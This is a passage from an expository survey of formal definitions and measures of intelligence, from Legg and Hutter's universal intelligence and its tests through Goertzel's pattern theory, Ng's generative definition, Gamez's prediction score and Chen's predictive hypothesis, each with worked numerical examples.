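Calculating the score exactly would require computing *K*, which is uncomputable, and testing the agent in infinitely many environments for an unlimited number of steps. There is also no practical way to check that a given program will keep its total reward below 1.

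In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoided calculating *K* by generating programs from random bits, as in Solomonoff's coin-tossing experiment, so short programs come up more often. The agent's score, its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is its average reward over the sampled programs. An earlier test that did calculate complexities had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

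Legg and Veness represented environments as programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that produces random values. In each cycle, the program could read the agent's actions and returned an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. They discarded programs that needed more than 1,000 computing steps in any cycle. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that a random agent would score zero.

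They tested six agents, all but MC-AIXI on samples of 10,000 programs. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, MC-AIXI scored highest, followed by three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. An agent that tracks the average reward for each action but ignores observations came fifth, and the random agent came last. MC-AIXI did not come first in shorter episodes, apparently because its complex model takes a long time to learn. Simulating more possible futures consistently raised its score. Letting it use more history seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight, although the margin of error was too large to be certain.

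The sampled environments were less trivial than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's 95% estimate suggests. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more. A long program can still describe a simple environment, so these lengths only put an upper limit on complexity. Legg and Veness often couldn't work out what a program did once it reached about 30 symbols.

The ranking matched what Legg and Veness expected, and it stayed the same when they changed details such as the number of symbols the machine could store in each cell. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the test's results match expert opinion about a few similar algorithms. They used only one programming language and did not test people or animals.

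### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for any person, animal or machine, however fast or slow, and that an examiner could stop at any time. They replaced *K* with a measure that adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its longest response time within a limited number of steps. This measure is computable and gives slow environments a higher complexity.

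They also restricted the environments. At every point, the agent's actions must be able to affect its rewards within a set number of steps, which rules out Hutter's heaven and hell. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and a random agent must average 0. The test uses the agent's average reward, so an agent can't improve its score just by acting more often.

One of their examples is a 9-by-9 grid on which two objects, Good and Evil, move along repeating paths. The agent's reward rises as it gets closer to Good and falls as it gets closer to Evil:

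reward = 1/(distance to Good + 1) − 1/(distance to Evil + 1)

An agent on the same square as Good, with Evil four squares away, earns 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. To keep earning this much, it has to work out Good's path and follow it. Longer and less regular paths make the environment more complex.

The test starts at complexity level 1 with a time limit of one microsecond. After each environment, the time limit rises by half and the complexity level *ξ* changes to *ξ* + *ξ* × reward/2, so an average reward of 0.5 at level 4 moves the agent up to level 5, and −0.5 moves it down to level 3. The test never repeats an environment. The score is the average reward over all the environments so far. An agent could fail on purpose to get back to easier environments, but moving down a long way requires large negative rewards, which lower its score.

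Starting at one microsecond puts slow agents at a disadvantage. After about four minutes, the test would have used 46 environments, and the first 35 would have lasted less than a second each. A person who needed a second to act would get 0 in all of those and, even with perfect results in the other 11, would score only 0.24. Some people would consider speed part of intelligence, but in this test it can easily obscure an agent's other abilities. The score gets fairer as the test goes on, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also describe a version that counts actions instead of time.

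Hernández-Orallo and Dowe published a test design without experimental results. Legg and Veness describe a later trial of a simplified test, run by a group that included Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, in which people did no better than basic Q-learning. The environments had only three, six or nine states with random connections between them, and Legg and Veness suspected that this structure suits algorithms better than people. Their explanation is plausible, and the simplified test differed greatly from universal intelligence. But if people can only match a simple algorithm, either the test measures something other than general intelligence or people have less general intelligence than they think.

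### From AGI to ASI

Legg and Hutter returned to their score as co-authors of *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report describes a continuum of machine intelligence with AIXI at its upper end. It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must do better, across virtually all tasks, than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

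They say they don't use the score literally, and they don't calculate it for any system. Their definitions of AGI and ASI depend on comparisons with people, while the formula provides the idea of a continuum with an upper limit. It is unclear where the human level would fall on that continuum, since Legg and Hutter didn't know how well people would score over all computable environments. The report suggests that one could count only tasks of current or future human interest, but this would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI.

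Genewein and colleagues also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the model's architecture and training method, or given the same training data before the comparison. A more specialized system might still beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, and AIXI's advantage appears only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

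They see a possible connection between the theory and current AI. Training a large model to predict text can approximate Solomonoff's predictor, and adding search and planning would supply the rest of AIXI's method. This suggests that the present approach could go a long way, though they call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive. They point out that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and reliable planning.

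They concede several other weaknesses. The known approximations to AIXI are impractical, and brute-force versions need rapidly growing computing power for steady improvements. The theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. AIXI is also uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so it can't consider an environment that contains itself or another AIXI. They credit *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with addressing this problem by extending the theory to agents that can reason about others like themselves.

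They also acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for a system that has to be useful in ours. Leaving out the irrelevant worlds would require strong assumptions about which are irrelevant. A milder option is to choose a reference machine on which realistic environments have short programs. Legg and Veness had suggested a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, but chose BF for their first tests because it was much easier to set up.

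## Intelligence as finding and using patterns

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "AGI", thinks a definition of intelligence should suit minds with limited resources in particular environments. Such minds are always better at some things than others. Goertzel and Monroe (2017) point out in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* that people are much smarter in three dimensions than they would be in seventeen.

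Goertzel's philosophy of mind, *patternism*, starts from the premise that mind is made of pattern. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) describes a mind as a system for recognizing patterns in itself and in the world, including patterns about which procedures tend to achieve which goals in which contexts. A dog has recognized a pattern of this last kind if it has learned that waiting by the door leads to a walk when its owner is home but not when the house is empty.

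In Goertzel's view, intelligence is partly the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, where something is complex if it contains a rich variety of patterns. A record of a trillion coin flips has enormous Kolmogorov complexity but hardly any patterns, so it isn't complex in this sense.

### What counts as a pattern

A pattern in an object is a way of producing it that costs less than the object itself. Formally, a pair (*f*, *x*) is a pattern in *y* if

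*f* ∗ *x* = *y* and *σ*(*f*) + *σ*(*x*) < *σ*(*y*)

The symbol ∗ stands for some way of combining two things, such as applying an instruction to a piece of data. *σ* measures cost, for example length in some language. The *intensity* of the pattern is the saving as a fraction of the original cost:

intensity = (*σ*(*y*) − *σ*(*f*) − *σ*(*x*)) / *σ*(*y*)

If each symbol has a complexity of 1 and an instruction to repeat has a complexity of 2, the string 01010101 has a complexity of 8 when written out. "Repeat four times" applied to 01 has a complexity of 2 + 2 = 4, so this pair is a pattern with intensity 0.5. "Repeat twice" applied to 0101 is also a pattern, but its complexity is 6, so its intensity is 0.25. If repetition is the only instruction available, the string 01101000 contains no pattern. These results depend on the complexity assigned to each element. If the instruction to repeat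 had a complexity of 6, "repeat 01 four times" would be as complex as the string and would no longer be a pattern.

A pattern of this kind describes something that already exists. "Repeat 01 four times" produces the eight symbols and stops, so it doesn't help an agent predict the ninth. To make predictions from patterns, Goertzel uses a prior that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Solomonoff's prior is a special case, but Goertzel also allows other measures of simplicity, including running time. One can also use several measures together. A short, slow program and a long, fast one may then both count as simple, because neither is simpler on every measure.

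In the newer version of the theory, an object's complexity is the complexity of the simplest way to build it from other things. Under this measure alone, no pair that builds the object could be simpler than the object itself. Goertzel's definition avoids this problem by using two sets of operations. It measures the object's complexity with a basic set, which includes operations such as placing symbols side by side, and lets the pair use a larger set that also includes operations such as repetition. The complexity of the operation itself now counts too.

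Goertzel uses these definitions to explain why hierarchies are so common in thought. In the example above, 01 helps to form a pattern in 01010101, which helps to form a pattern in a string twice as long. 01 also helps to form a pattern in that longer string. Goertzel proves that this holds in general, at least approximately, if building something up in a different order takes about the same effort. Patterns then form layers, with smaller patterns as parts of larger ones.

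### Pragmatic general intelligence

To score agents, Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, modified universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's simplicity-weighted sum of rewards. In their score, each environment comes with its own rewards. Goertzel separates the two, so that one environment can serve many goals, and gives the agent its current goal as an extra input. A goal is a function that turns a stretch of history into rewards. The *pragmatic general intelligence* of an agent *π* is

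Π(*π*) = Σ *ν*(*μ*) × *γ*(*g*, *μ*) × *V*(*π*, *μ*, *g*), summed over environments *μ* and goals *g*

*ν*(*μ*) is the weight of the environment, *γ*(*g*, *μ*) is the weight of the goal in that environment, and *V* is how much of the goal the agent is expected to achieve. The full formula also limits the sum to periods that make sense for the goal, since three moves, for example, are too few to judge an attempt to win at chess.

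The main change is that *ν* and *γ* can be any distributions. Agents A and B from the earlier comparison show how much this matters. With Legg and Hutter's weights, A won by 0.113 to 0.063. Suppose instead that the two environments are equally common in the agents' lives, with one goal in each:

| Agent | Reward in the simpler environment (weight 0.5) | Reward in the more complex environment (weight 0.5) | Pragmatic general intelligence |
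|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The ranking is now reversed, although neither agent has changed. A leads only if the simpler environment has more than about 71% of the total weight, and it has 99% under Legg and Hutter's weighting.

Legg and Hutter refused to count efficiency, but Goertzel offers a version that does. *Efficient pragmatic general intelligence* divides each achievement by the computational resources the agent used, which Goertzel combines into a single number. If B needed two units of resources in each environment and A only one, B's score would fall to 0.375 and A would be ahead again. (How quickly an agent learns is a separate matter.)

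Dividing by resources can give a high score to a nearly useless device that uses very few resources, because an agent that achieves a hundredth of a goal with a hundredth of the resources scores the same as one that achieves all of it. The formula also averages over the possible amounts of resources after dividing, which can favor erratic resource use. Suppose one agent always uses 10 units, while another uses 1 unit half the time and 100 units otherwise. If both always succeed, the erratic agent scores 0.505 and the steady one 0.1, even though the erratic agent uses about five times as much on average. Goertzel also suggests treating low resource use as a separate objective, which would avoid the division.

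Goertzel measures generality separately, as *intellectual breadth*. The measure multiplies the agent's efficient achievement in each context by the context's weight, then rescales the results into shares that add up to 1. Breadth is the entropy of these shares, which is higher when they are more even. With equal weights and equal resources, A's breadth is 0 because all of its achievement comes from one environment. B's shares are one third and two thirds, so its breadth is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1.

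Breadth is a poor measure of skill. An agent that earned 0.1 in both environments would have the maximum breadth of 1 bit, more than B, despite doing much worse than B in each. Breadth also depends on the weights. With Legg and Hutter's weights, over 98% of B's achievement comes from the simpler environment, and B's breadth falls to about 0.11 bits.

### Who chooses the weights

One objection to this freedom is that the choice of distributions determines how intelligent an agent is rated. The formula allows all the weight to be put on winning at chess, and Deep Blue would then score higher than nearly everyone. Measuring breadth wouldn't reveal the problem, because every agent has a breadth of 0 when there is only one context.

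Goertzel and Monroe concede much of this. They say a weakness of such measures is that the result always depends on who defines complexity. They write that the choice may not matter in the very long run, but that real intelligence always operates on a medium scale, where it does matter. They add that much of intelligence might consist of finding the right language for describing reality and the right way to measure complexity, in which case optimizing within a given language would be mere "mathematical crunching".

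Goertzel replies that the world an agent lives in should determine the weights. *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) proposed the *embodied communication prior*, which counts something as simple if it is easy to communicate within a community of agents with bodies. "The cup behind you" is simple in this sense because a speaker can point to the cup, even though a program that found it in a camera image might be long. Some short programs are not simple in this sense because their behavior is very hard to explain or demonstrate.

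According to a related principle, *mind-world correspondence*, an intelligent system with limited resources must share many of the large-scale patterns of its environment. Goertzel and Monroe think hierarchy, for example, is useful to the human mind because our part of the universe is full of hierarchical structures.

This reply makes the weights something researchers can investigate, and the 2010 paper describes a method for estimating an agent's score by observing it in its real environment. But the reply doesn't provide a common scale for different kinds of minds. A prior based on communication suits people and perhaps dolphins, but it suits octopuses much less because they live mostly alone. The reply is also somewhat circular. Goertzel argues that the prior favours systems with separate memories for facts, skills and episodes, much like ours, but one would expect a prior drawn from human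 social life to favour human-like minds.

Still, the formula has some content apart from the distributions, because an agent that does at least as well as another in every context scores at least as high whatever the weights. The weights decide the result only when each agent is better at something, as with A and B, but most interesting comparisons are of this kind. Legg and Hutter's score also requires a choice of reference machine, but it fixes much more in advance. Goertzel's formula is better seen as a template that becomes a definition once somebody supplies the goals and environments.

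### Open-ended intelligence

Even with good weights, the formula requires someone to have already specified the goals. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) objects that definitions based on maximizing a quantity, including an early one by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, treat intelligence as a well-structured problem and don't explain why maximizing that quantity should indicate intelligence.

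Goertzel largely agrees. He regards goal achievement as one aspect of intelligence, and he and Monroe write that it covers only part of what is interesting about people, dolphins and crows. Goertzel doubts that any number, or list of numbers, could capture the whole of intelligence. He suggests several other quantities to measure in an intelligent system. *Joy* is the persistence of patterns over time, *growth* is the creation of new ones, and *choice* is a self-referential pattern in which the number of distinctions falls. These quantities describe what happens in a system and don't depend on an outside task. On their own they are poor guides to intelligence. A salt crystal, for example, would score high on joy because its structure persists.

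Goertzel turns to the philosopher David Weinbaum, also known as Weaver, for a general account of what goal achievement misses. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object to the usual model because it starts with a finished agent, a separate environment and a given goal. In the bet on 01010101, for example, somebody has already divided the world into 0s and 1s, set the payoffs and decided where the agent ends and the source begins. They think general intelligence begins earlier, when problems first take shape.

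They call this process *open-ended intelligence*. It is based on the philosopher Gilbert Simondon's idea of *individuation*, the gradual formation of individuals and the boundaries between them. One of their examples is an argument between two people, in which either person may change their mind and neither can be sure where the argument will lead. If the two resolve some of their differences, they form a new shared understanding that will shape what they do later. Weinbaum and Veitas's best example is evolution. An organism's abilities look like solutions to problems, but nobody stated those problems beforehand, and the problems become apparent only when one watches the organism in its environment. Weinbaum and Veitas think evolution deserves to be called general intelligence more than anything else does.

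They also argue that a universal goal covering all goals would be absurd, because actions that served some goals would harm the opposite ones. This is true of a single course of action. Suppose one goal rewards pressing a button and another rewards leaving it alone. If the two goals are equally likely and an agent doesn't know which applies, it will average half the reward whatever it does. But Goertzel's agent receives the goal as an input, so it can press the button only when that is rewarded. The argument therefore doesn't refute his score, though it does show that something must supply the goal.

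In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel says Weinbaum comes much closer than Hutter to the core of general intelligence. He paraphrases Weinbaum's idea as a system's ability to maintain itself as an individual and to transform itself into something beyond its current reality, in unpredictable situations and with limited resources. Hutter's computable agent, AIXI*tl*, might do poorly at both if anyone could build it, no matter how much reward it earned.

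He applies the same idea to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary superintelligence that tries to cover the universe with paperclips. He argues that an open-ended intelligence wouldn't do this because doing so would destroy its own individuality, and that a system that did would be more like an atom bomb than a general intelligence. But this only changes what we call such a system, which could still plan, predict and defeat its opponents and would be just as dangerous.

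Open-ended intelligence does badly on exactness, one of Carnap's tests. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves say that one can never speak of the concept clearly. It also differs greatly from ordinary usage, since they attribute a limited intelligence to rivers, stars and wars. Goertzel has attempted a rough formalization in which an observer identifies a chain of systems, each a continuation of the one before, and rates the chain by the complexity of its environment and of its interactions with that environment. This is somewhat more exact, but the observer decides what counts as a system and as a continuation, which brings back the problem of who chooses.

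### Generating new examples of a concept

The more recent *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to generate samples from a category, given samples from that category. Like the earlier accounts, this definition emphasizes regularities, but it doesn't refer to compression or goals. Ng wants it to also cover systems such as image generators, which have no obvious environment or reward. Under this definition, a system that has seen some drawings in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli is intelligent in that category if it can produce more.

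To make this exact, Ng uses *distinguishers*, which are judges or tests that give each sample a number between 0 and 1. A scoring rule, such as taking the average, combines the numbers for a set of samples. If *S* is the set of given samples and *Ŝ* the set of generated ones, then

Δ(*S*, *Ŝ*) = the largest value, over all distinguishers *f*, of | score of *f* on *S* − score of *f* on *Ŝ* |

The system is *ε*-intelligent in the category if Δ is at most the tolerance *ε*. The Turing test is a special case in which the category is human replies and the distinguishers are human judges.

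Suppose the given samples are 0101 and 010101, and the only distinguisher measures the share of neighbouring symbols that differ. Both samples score 1. A system that generates 01010101 also scores 1, so Δ is 0. One that generates 01011101 scores 5/7, so Δ is about 0.29, which passes with a tolerance of 0.3 but fails with 0.1. For 10101010, Δ is also 0, but it rises to 1 if we add a distinguisher that checks whether a string starts with 0. We therefore can't tell from the samples alone whether 10101010 belongs to the category.

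Intelligence in this sense is always relative to a category. Ng gives the example of pigeons that learned, in 15 to 30 days, to classify images of breast tissue as cancerous or healthy with up to 95% accuracy. The pigeons are intelligent in that category even though they can't speak or write code. An intelligence is more general if it can generate samples in more categories.

The definition's weakest point is its treatment of copying. If a system returns the samples it received, every distinguisher gives both sets the same score, so Δ is 0 and a photocopier would count as perfectly intelligent in every category. Ng holds that a person who had memorized all of Wikipedia would be more intelligent at answering questions from it than someone who hadn't. This is hard to reconcile with the everyday idea that people show intelligence when they can't rely on memory.

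*Similarity Field Theory* (Ng, 2025), a longer follow-up, counts only examples that are not already in the system. It replaces the single gap with several measurements, based on a score from 0 to 1 for how similar each output is to the concept. *Coverage* is the share of outputs above a chosen threshold, *fidelity* is their average similarity, and *breadth* is the number of effectively different outputs. Counting only new examples rules out exact copies, but a system could still produce examples that count by changing one pixel in each picture it was given.

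Ng also proves that fidelity limits breadth, because two outputs that are both very similar to the same concept will usually be fairly similar to each other. Suppose ten outputs each have a similarity of at least 0.9 to the concept, in both directions. If similarity carries over fully, any two of them have a similarity of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to each other, so the ten amount to at most 10/(1 + 9 × 0.81), or about 1.2, different outputs. The limit is higher when similarity carries over less reliably.

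The original paper presents Legg and Hutter's measure as a "facet" of the definition. The category is the set of behaviours that maximize expected reward in a particular environment, and the distinguisher is the environment's reward signal. This works reasonably well for a single environment. If the best possible reward is 1, an agent that earns 0.9 has a gap of 0.1, so a smaller gap means a higher reward. But the definition assumes that the agent has received samples of the best behaviour, whereas Legg and Hutter's agents must discover it by trial and error.

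The match fails once there is more than one environment, because Ng's definition takes the largest gap while Legg and Hutter add up weighted rewards. With one distinguisher for each environment, and a best possible reward of 1 in both, A has gaps of 0.1 and 1.0, for a result of 1.0. B has gaps of 0.5 and 0, for a result of 0.5. Since a smaller result is better, B ranks above A, although A has the higher universal intelligence. A single distinguisher that computes Legg and Hutter's weighted sum could restore their ranking, but the ranking would then come from their formula.

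## Intelligence as forecasting joined to evaluation

Solomonoff's account focuses on forecasting, Legg and Hutter's on reward, and Goertzel's on patterns. One can also treat these as parts of a single process in which an intelligent agent recognizes patterns in its experience, uses them to estimate the probability of each outcome after each possible action, and chooses an action using an evaluation measure that scores the outcomes. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly distinguishes predicting what will happen from steering towards some outcomes rather than others.

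### One rule for choosing

The whole view fits into one rule. Choose the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *P*(*o* | history, *a*) × *E*(*o*), summed over outcomes *o*

*P* is the forecast probability that outcome *o* follows if the agent takes action *a*, and *E*(*o*) is the score the evaluation measure gives that outcome. An outcome can be a single reward or everything that happens to the agent from now on.

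In the bet on 01010101, an agent that gives the next 0 a probability of 0.996 accepts, because accepting has an expected value of about 0.396. An agent that never noticed the alternation might have only the fair-coin hypothesis. It would forecast 0.5 and decline, because accepting would have an expected value of −0.1. Another agent might notice the alternation but give equal weight to the source that switches to 1s after eight symbols. It would also forecast 0.5 and decline for the same reason. A fourth agent might forecast 0.996 but need its 0.6 for the bus home. If it scores losing the money as −200, accepting has an expected value of about −0.4, so it declines too.

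Someone who saw only these choices couldn't tell which agent had missed the pattern, which had weighted its hypotheses oddly, and which had good reasons to avoid the bet.

AIXI doesn't need to search for patterns, because it starts with every computable hypothesis. An agent with limited resources has to find a few good hypotheses first, which is why pattern recognition is a separate component of the three-part view.

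The rule describes what an agent accomplishes and doesn't require a separate component for each part. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement points out that the stock market predicts company earnings and the program Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate, but their internals have little in common. The supplement supports its division with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says roughly that an agent pursuing some outcomes over others is either inefficient or acts as if it had probabilities and a utility function, which is one kind of evaluation measure. The fox in Aesop's fable is inefficient because, when it can't reach some grapes, it changes its forecast of how they taste and decides they were probably sour. If it later refuses to buy the same grapes cheaply, it has either wasted energy on jumping or missed a good meal.

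Forecasting and evaluation are hard to separate in practice. A physicist who wants better predictions may have to design an experiment, build the apparatus and find stronger magnets halfway through. Even thinking involves choosing what to think about next. A very good predictor may therefore already be choosing actions, at least while it works out its predictions.

### The agent's weights and the tester's weights

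The earlier accounts fill in the rule differently:

| Account | Hypotheses the agent considers | Weights the agent uses | Weights the tester uses | What is evaluated | Do resources count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's predictor | All computable sources | Simpler sources count more | None | Nothing | No |
| AIXI | All computable environments | Simpler environments count more | None | Total reward | No, except in AIXI*tl* |
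| Universal intelligence | Any | Any | Simpler environments count more | Total reward, limited to 1 | No |
| Pragmatic general intelligence | Any | Any | Any distributions over environments and goals | Achievement of the current goal | Only in the efficient version |

(Ng's definition doesn't fit the table, because generating new examples of a concept needn't involve a forecast or a choice between actions.)

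The agent's weights determine its forecasts, while the tester's weights determine how much each environment contributes to the agent's score. Both can have the form 2^(−*K*), which makes them easy to confuse. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) describes universal intelligence as an average of expected reward in which each environment is weighted by its universal prior probability. Those are the tester's weights, and a tester can use them to score Deep Blue even though Deep Blue doesn't use them itself.

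Suppose a tester offers two agents the bet on 01010101. One accepts because it expects the alternation to continue, and the other declines because it expects a switch to 1s. If the tester gives a weight of 0.9 to the source that keeps alternating and 0.1 to the one that switches, the agent that accepts scores 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the other scores 0. With equal weights, the agent that accepts scores −0.1 and comes second, although neither agent has changed its reasoning.

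An agent does best on such a test when it weights environments the same way the tester does. AIXI has the highest universal intelligence because it averages over environments using the same weights as the score. If the tester used different weights, AIXI would no longer be guaranteed the highest score, however well it planned.

### Measuring prediction alone

The computer scientist David Gamez thinks a measure of intelligence can leave out evaluation. *P* (Gamez, 2025) proposes a score based on the hypothesis that prediction is the most important component of intelligence. The score adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions as the agent interacts with its normal environment, and uses Kolmogorov complexity to account for the complexity of the predictions and the perceived environment. It is intended to place people, animals and AI systems on a single scale where "twice as intelligent"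 would be meaningful.

Gamez set out an earlier version in *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). Gamez chose prediction over reward partly to separate an agent's understanding of its environment from its goals and its ability to achieve them. Another reason was that a perfect predictor could plan the actions most likely to achieve whatever goals it had.

The 2021 version tests an agent on its own future internal states, such as its sensor readings. Gamez imagines a small robot, a dog and a person in the same room. The robot detects only distances, the dog smells far more than the person does, and the person sees more colours and recognizes a map on the wall. It would be unfair to test the person on smells or the dog on colours, so each has to predict what it will sense.

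The measure compares the predicted probabilities *p* with the actual probabilities *q* using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch:

*H*(*p*, *q*) = √( ½ Σ (√*pᵢ* − √*qᵢ*)² )

The agent's score in one environment is then

(*K*/*L*) × Σ (1 − *H*), summed over all its predictions in every state of the environment that it can distinguish

*L* is the length of the agent's predictions when written out, and *K* is their length after compression. If the source prints a 0 after 01010101, a forecast of 0.996 gets a match of about 0.96.

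If two environments are similar, adding an agent's scores in them would reward it twice for learning nearly the same thing. Gamez therefore multiplies the sum by a ratio, the complexity of the environments taken together divided by the total of their separate complexities. An agent that scores 10 in each of two almost identical environments gets about 10 overall, because the ratio is close to ½. If the environments have nothing in common, the ratio is close to 1 and the agent gets about 20.

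Gamez calls the result *crystallized* intelligence, borrowing the psychologists' term for stored ability. *Fluid* intelligence is the rate at which the crystallized score rises. An agent that has learned all it can about its surroundings therefore has a fluid intelligence of zero until it meets something new.

A random 50–50 forecast still gets a match of about 0.46 when the next symbol is certain to be 0. Gamez suggested subtracting the match that random guessing would get, as some multiple-choice tests do. The good forecast would then get about 0.50 and the guess 0. But an agent that gave the true symbol a probability of only 0.004 would get −0.43, and Gamez wasn't sure how to interpret negative intelligence. Gamez also suggested taking a logarithm, since scores could otherwise become enormous for large systems in complex environments.

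Multiplying by *K*/*L* makes complex predictions count more, whereas Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments. Gamez thereby avoids Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's complaint that a few trivial environments dominate the score. However, the factor depends on the agent's own predictions, so it could wrongly reward an agent for complicating them on purpose. Suppose the right answer is always certain and an agent always gives it a probability of 0.99. These predictions compress to almost nothing. If the agent instead switched at random between 0.98 and 0.99, its match would fall by at most 0.03, but its predictions would be much harder to compress and its score could rise a lot.

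Gamez identifies a related problem in which a system could create many internal counters that go up by 1 at every step, then predict them perfectly. Each counter would add only a little to the system's score, but the system could collect these points in every environment without learning anything about the environment itself. Gamez suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little statistical connection to the outside world.

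The 2021 experiment put a simulated agent in mazes made of walls, empty squares and rewards. The agent could sense its own square and the squares in front and on either side. It could turn or jump forward, and it predicted what its sensors would register after each move. Where it had no experience, it gave every possibility the same probability. The program first switched off the agent's learning, made it try every move from every position, and recorded what its sensors registered. It then switched learning back on and compared the agent's predictions with these results as the agent explored. The program could calculate crystallized and fluid intelligence in real time.

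Gamez tested the 2025 measure in two experiments, one with an agent in a virtual maze and one with an agent that predicted time-series data (values recorded one after another, like daily temperatures). The algorithm measured the agent's intelligence in both, which is evidence that the calculation is feasible for small artificial agents. The programmer of a maze agent already knows which of its processes count as predictions. Comparing a person with a dog would be much harder, because somebody would have to decide which of the many processes in a brain count as predictions.

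### When expectations do the work of goals

Some neuroscientists and philosophers think prediction is also the brain's main function. According to *predictive processing*, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below and receives back only the errors. The brain then adjusts its model to reduce future errors. If this is right, better predictors should be more intelligent, although Gamez concedes there is little evidence for the theory so far.

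*Active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, extends this idea to action. An organism can reduce a prediction error by changing its mind or by changing the world. If it expects to be warm but finds itself cold, it can revise the expectation or move into the sun. The quantity to be kept low is surprise:

surprise = −log *P*(observation)

Surprise is the same loss used in the earlier proof about Solomonoff's predictor. Organisms can't usually calculate it directly, so in the theory they minimise *free energy*, which is never smaller than surprise and is easier to work with.

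An obvious objection is that an organism could avoid surprise by sitting in a dark, silent room until it starved. Defenders of the theory reply that an animal expects to be fed, so hunger would surprise it. This reply rescues the theory by giving some expectations the role of goals. Suppose an animal expects to be warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1, and acts to make its expectations come true. In bits, warmth then has a score of log₂ 0.9, or about −0.15, and cold has a score of about −3.3. These numbers work as an evaluation measure, and they needn't match how often the animal is really warm. Active inference therefore still has an equivalent of *E* in the three-part rule. (In its fuller form, the theory also favours actions that reduce uncertainty.)

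The biological version of this view already connects prediction with action. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) treats intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, in which an organism with limited information reduces its uncertainty in a changing environment. On this account, accuracy matters because it helps the organism act well.

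### Predicting and benefiting

Chen's *Extended Predictive Hypothesis* explicitly adds benefit to prediction, defining intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The benefit has to result from the prediction, so staying dry by carrying an umbrella every day out of habit isn't a sign of intelligence on this definition.

Chen divides prediction into two kinds. One kind, *spontaneous* prediction, needs no outside trigger and can look a long way ahead, as in planning a route across a city. The planner must know the city, reason about what would happen on each route, and be willing to revise the forecast when new information arrives. For example, a baseball fan who thinks a team is very unlikely to score 20 runs should think it much more likely once the team has 19.

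*Reactive* prediction is a quick response to something that is already happening. When a truck approaches, people jump aside without working out its path. They rely on learned patterns, make a single guess, and stop predicting when the event is over. Chen thinks such predictions are too fast to involve feedback. This is doubtful for catching a ball, because people adjust as it approaches, so the line between the two kinds of prediction is probably less sharp than Chen suggests.

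Chen calls the ability to benefit *gainability*. It consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting states would be. Judging states is the *E* in the three-part rule, but thinking of actions is an addition, because in the rule the agent already has a list to choose from.

Chen shows why this addition matters with an example of two people who correctly predict a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil and waits for the price to fall. The other reserves olive presses cheaply in advance and makes a fortune renting them out when everyone needs one. Both made the same forecast and presumably both want money, but only one thought of the presses. Chen argues that the ability to think of such options is separate from prediction, since someone can be equally good at forecasting a chess game they are playing and one on television. That seems right, although having more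 ideas helps only if the agent can recognize the good ones.

### Two people who foresee rain

Chen's main example against defining intelligence as prediction alone is of two people who both foresee rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. By that definition, they are equally intelligent, but Chen thinks the one with the umbrella has shown more intelligence.

The three-part rule supports this verdict only if we know what the two people want. Suppose both put the chance of rain at 0.7, and both give carrying an umbrella a value of −1 and getting wet a value of −5. Taking the umbrella then has an expected value of −1 and leaving it at home −3.5, so the person who left it made a mistake. But if that person doesn't much mind the rain and gives getting wet a value of only −1, leaving the umbrella has an expected value of −0.7 and is the better choice. Chen accepts that judgements of intelligence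 depend partly on a person's beliefs and desires.

The person might also not own an umbrella, which is different from failing to think of one, and Chen's definition is unclear about how to treat this case. Luck is another problem, because on the 30% of such days when it stays dry, the person who sensibly carried an umbrella is slightly worse off. It is therefore better to judge people by the benefit they could reasonably expect, given their forecast and the actions available to them, than by the benefit they got. One could also average the results over many days, as Legg and Hutter do over many environments.

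Chen suggests testing prediction and gainability in *microworlds*, simulated settings that an examiner can control. For instance, a laundry robot might receive weather forecasts of varying accuracy. The examiner would ask it when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, then judge its predictions from its answers and its gain from how wet the clothes were at the end. To test whether the gain comes from the predictions, the examiner could also give the robot a misleading forecast and see whether its behaviour changed.

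Even with such a test, Chen doesn't say how to combine the two results. If one robot predicts the weather better and the other brings in drier clothes, the definition doesn't rank them. The three-part rule avoids this problem by counting a forecast only through its effect on the choice, but it gives no credit for accurate predictions that never affect a choice.

### Weather models and hidden rewards

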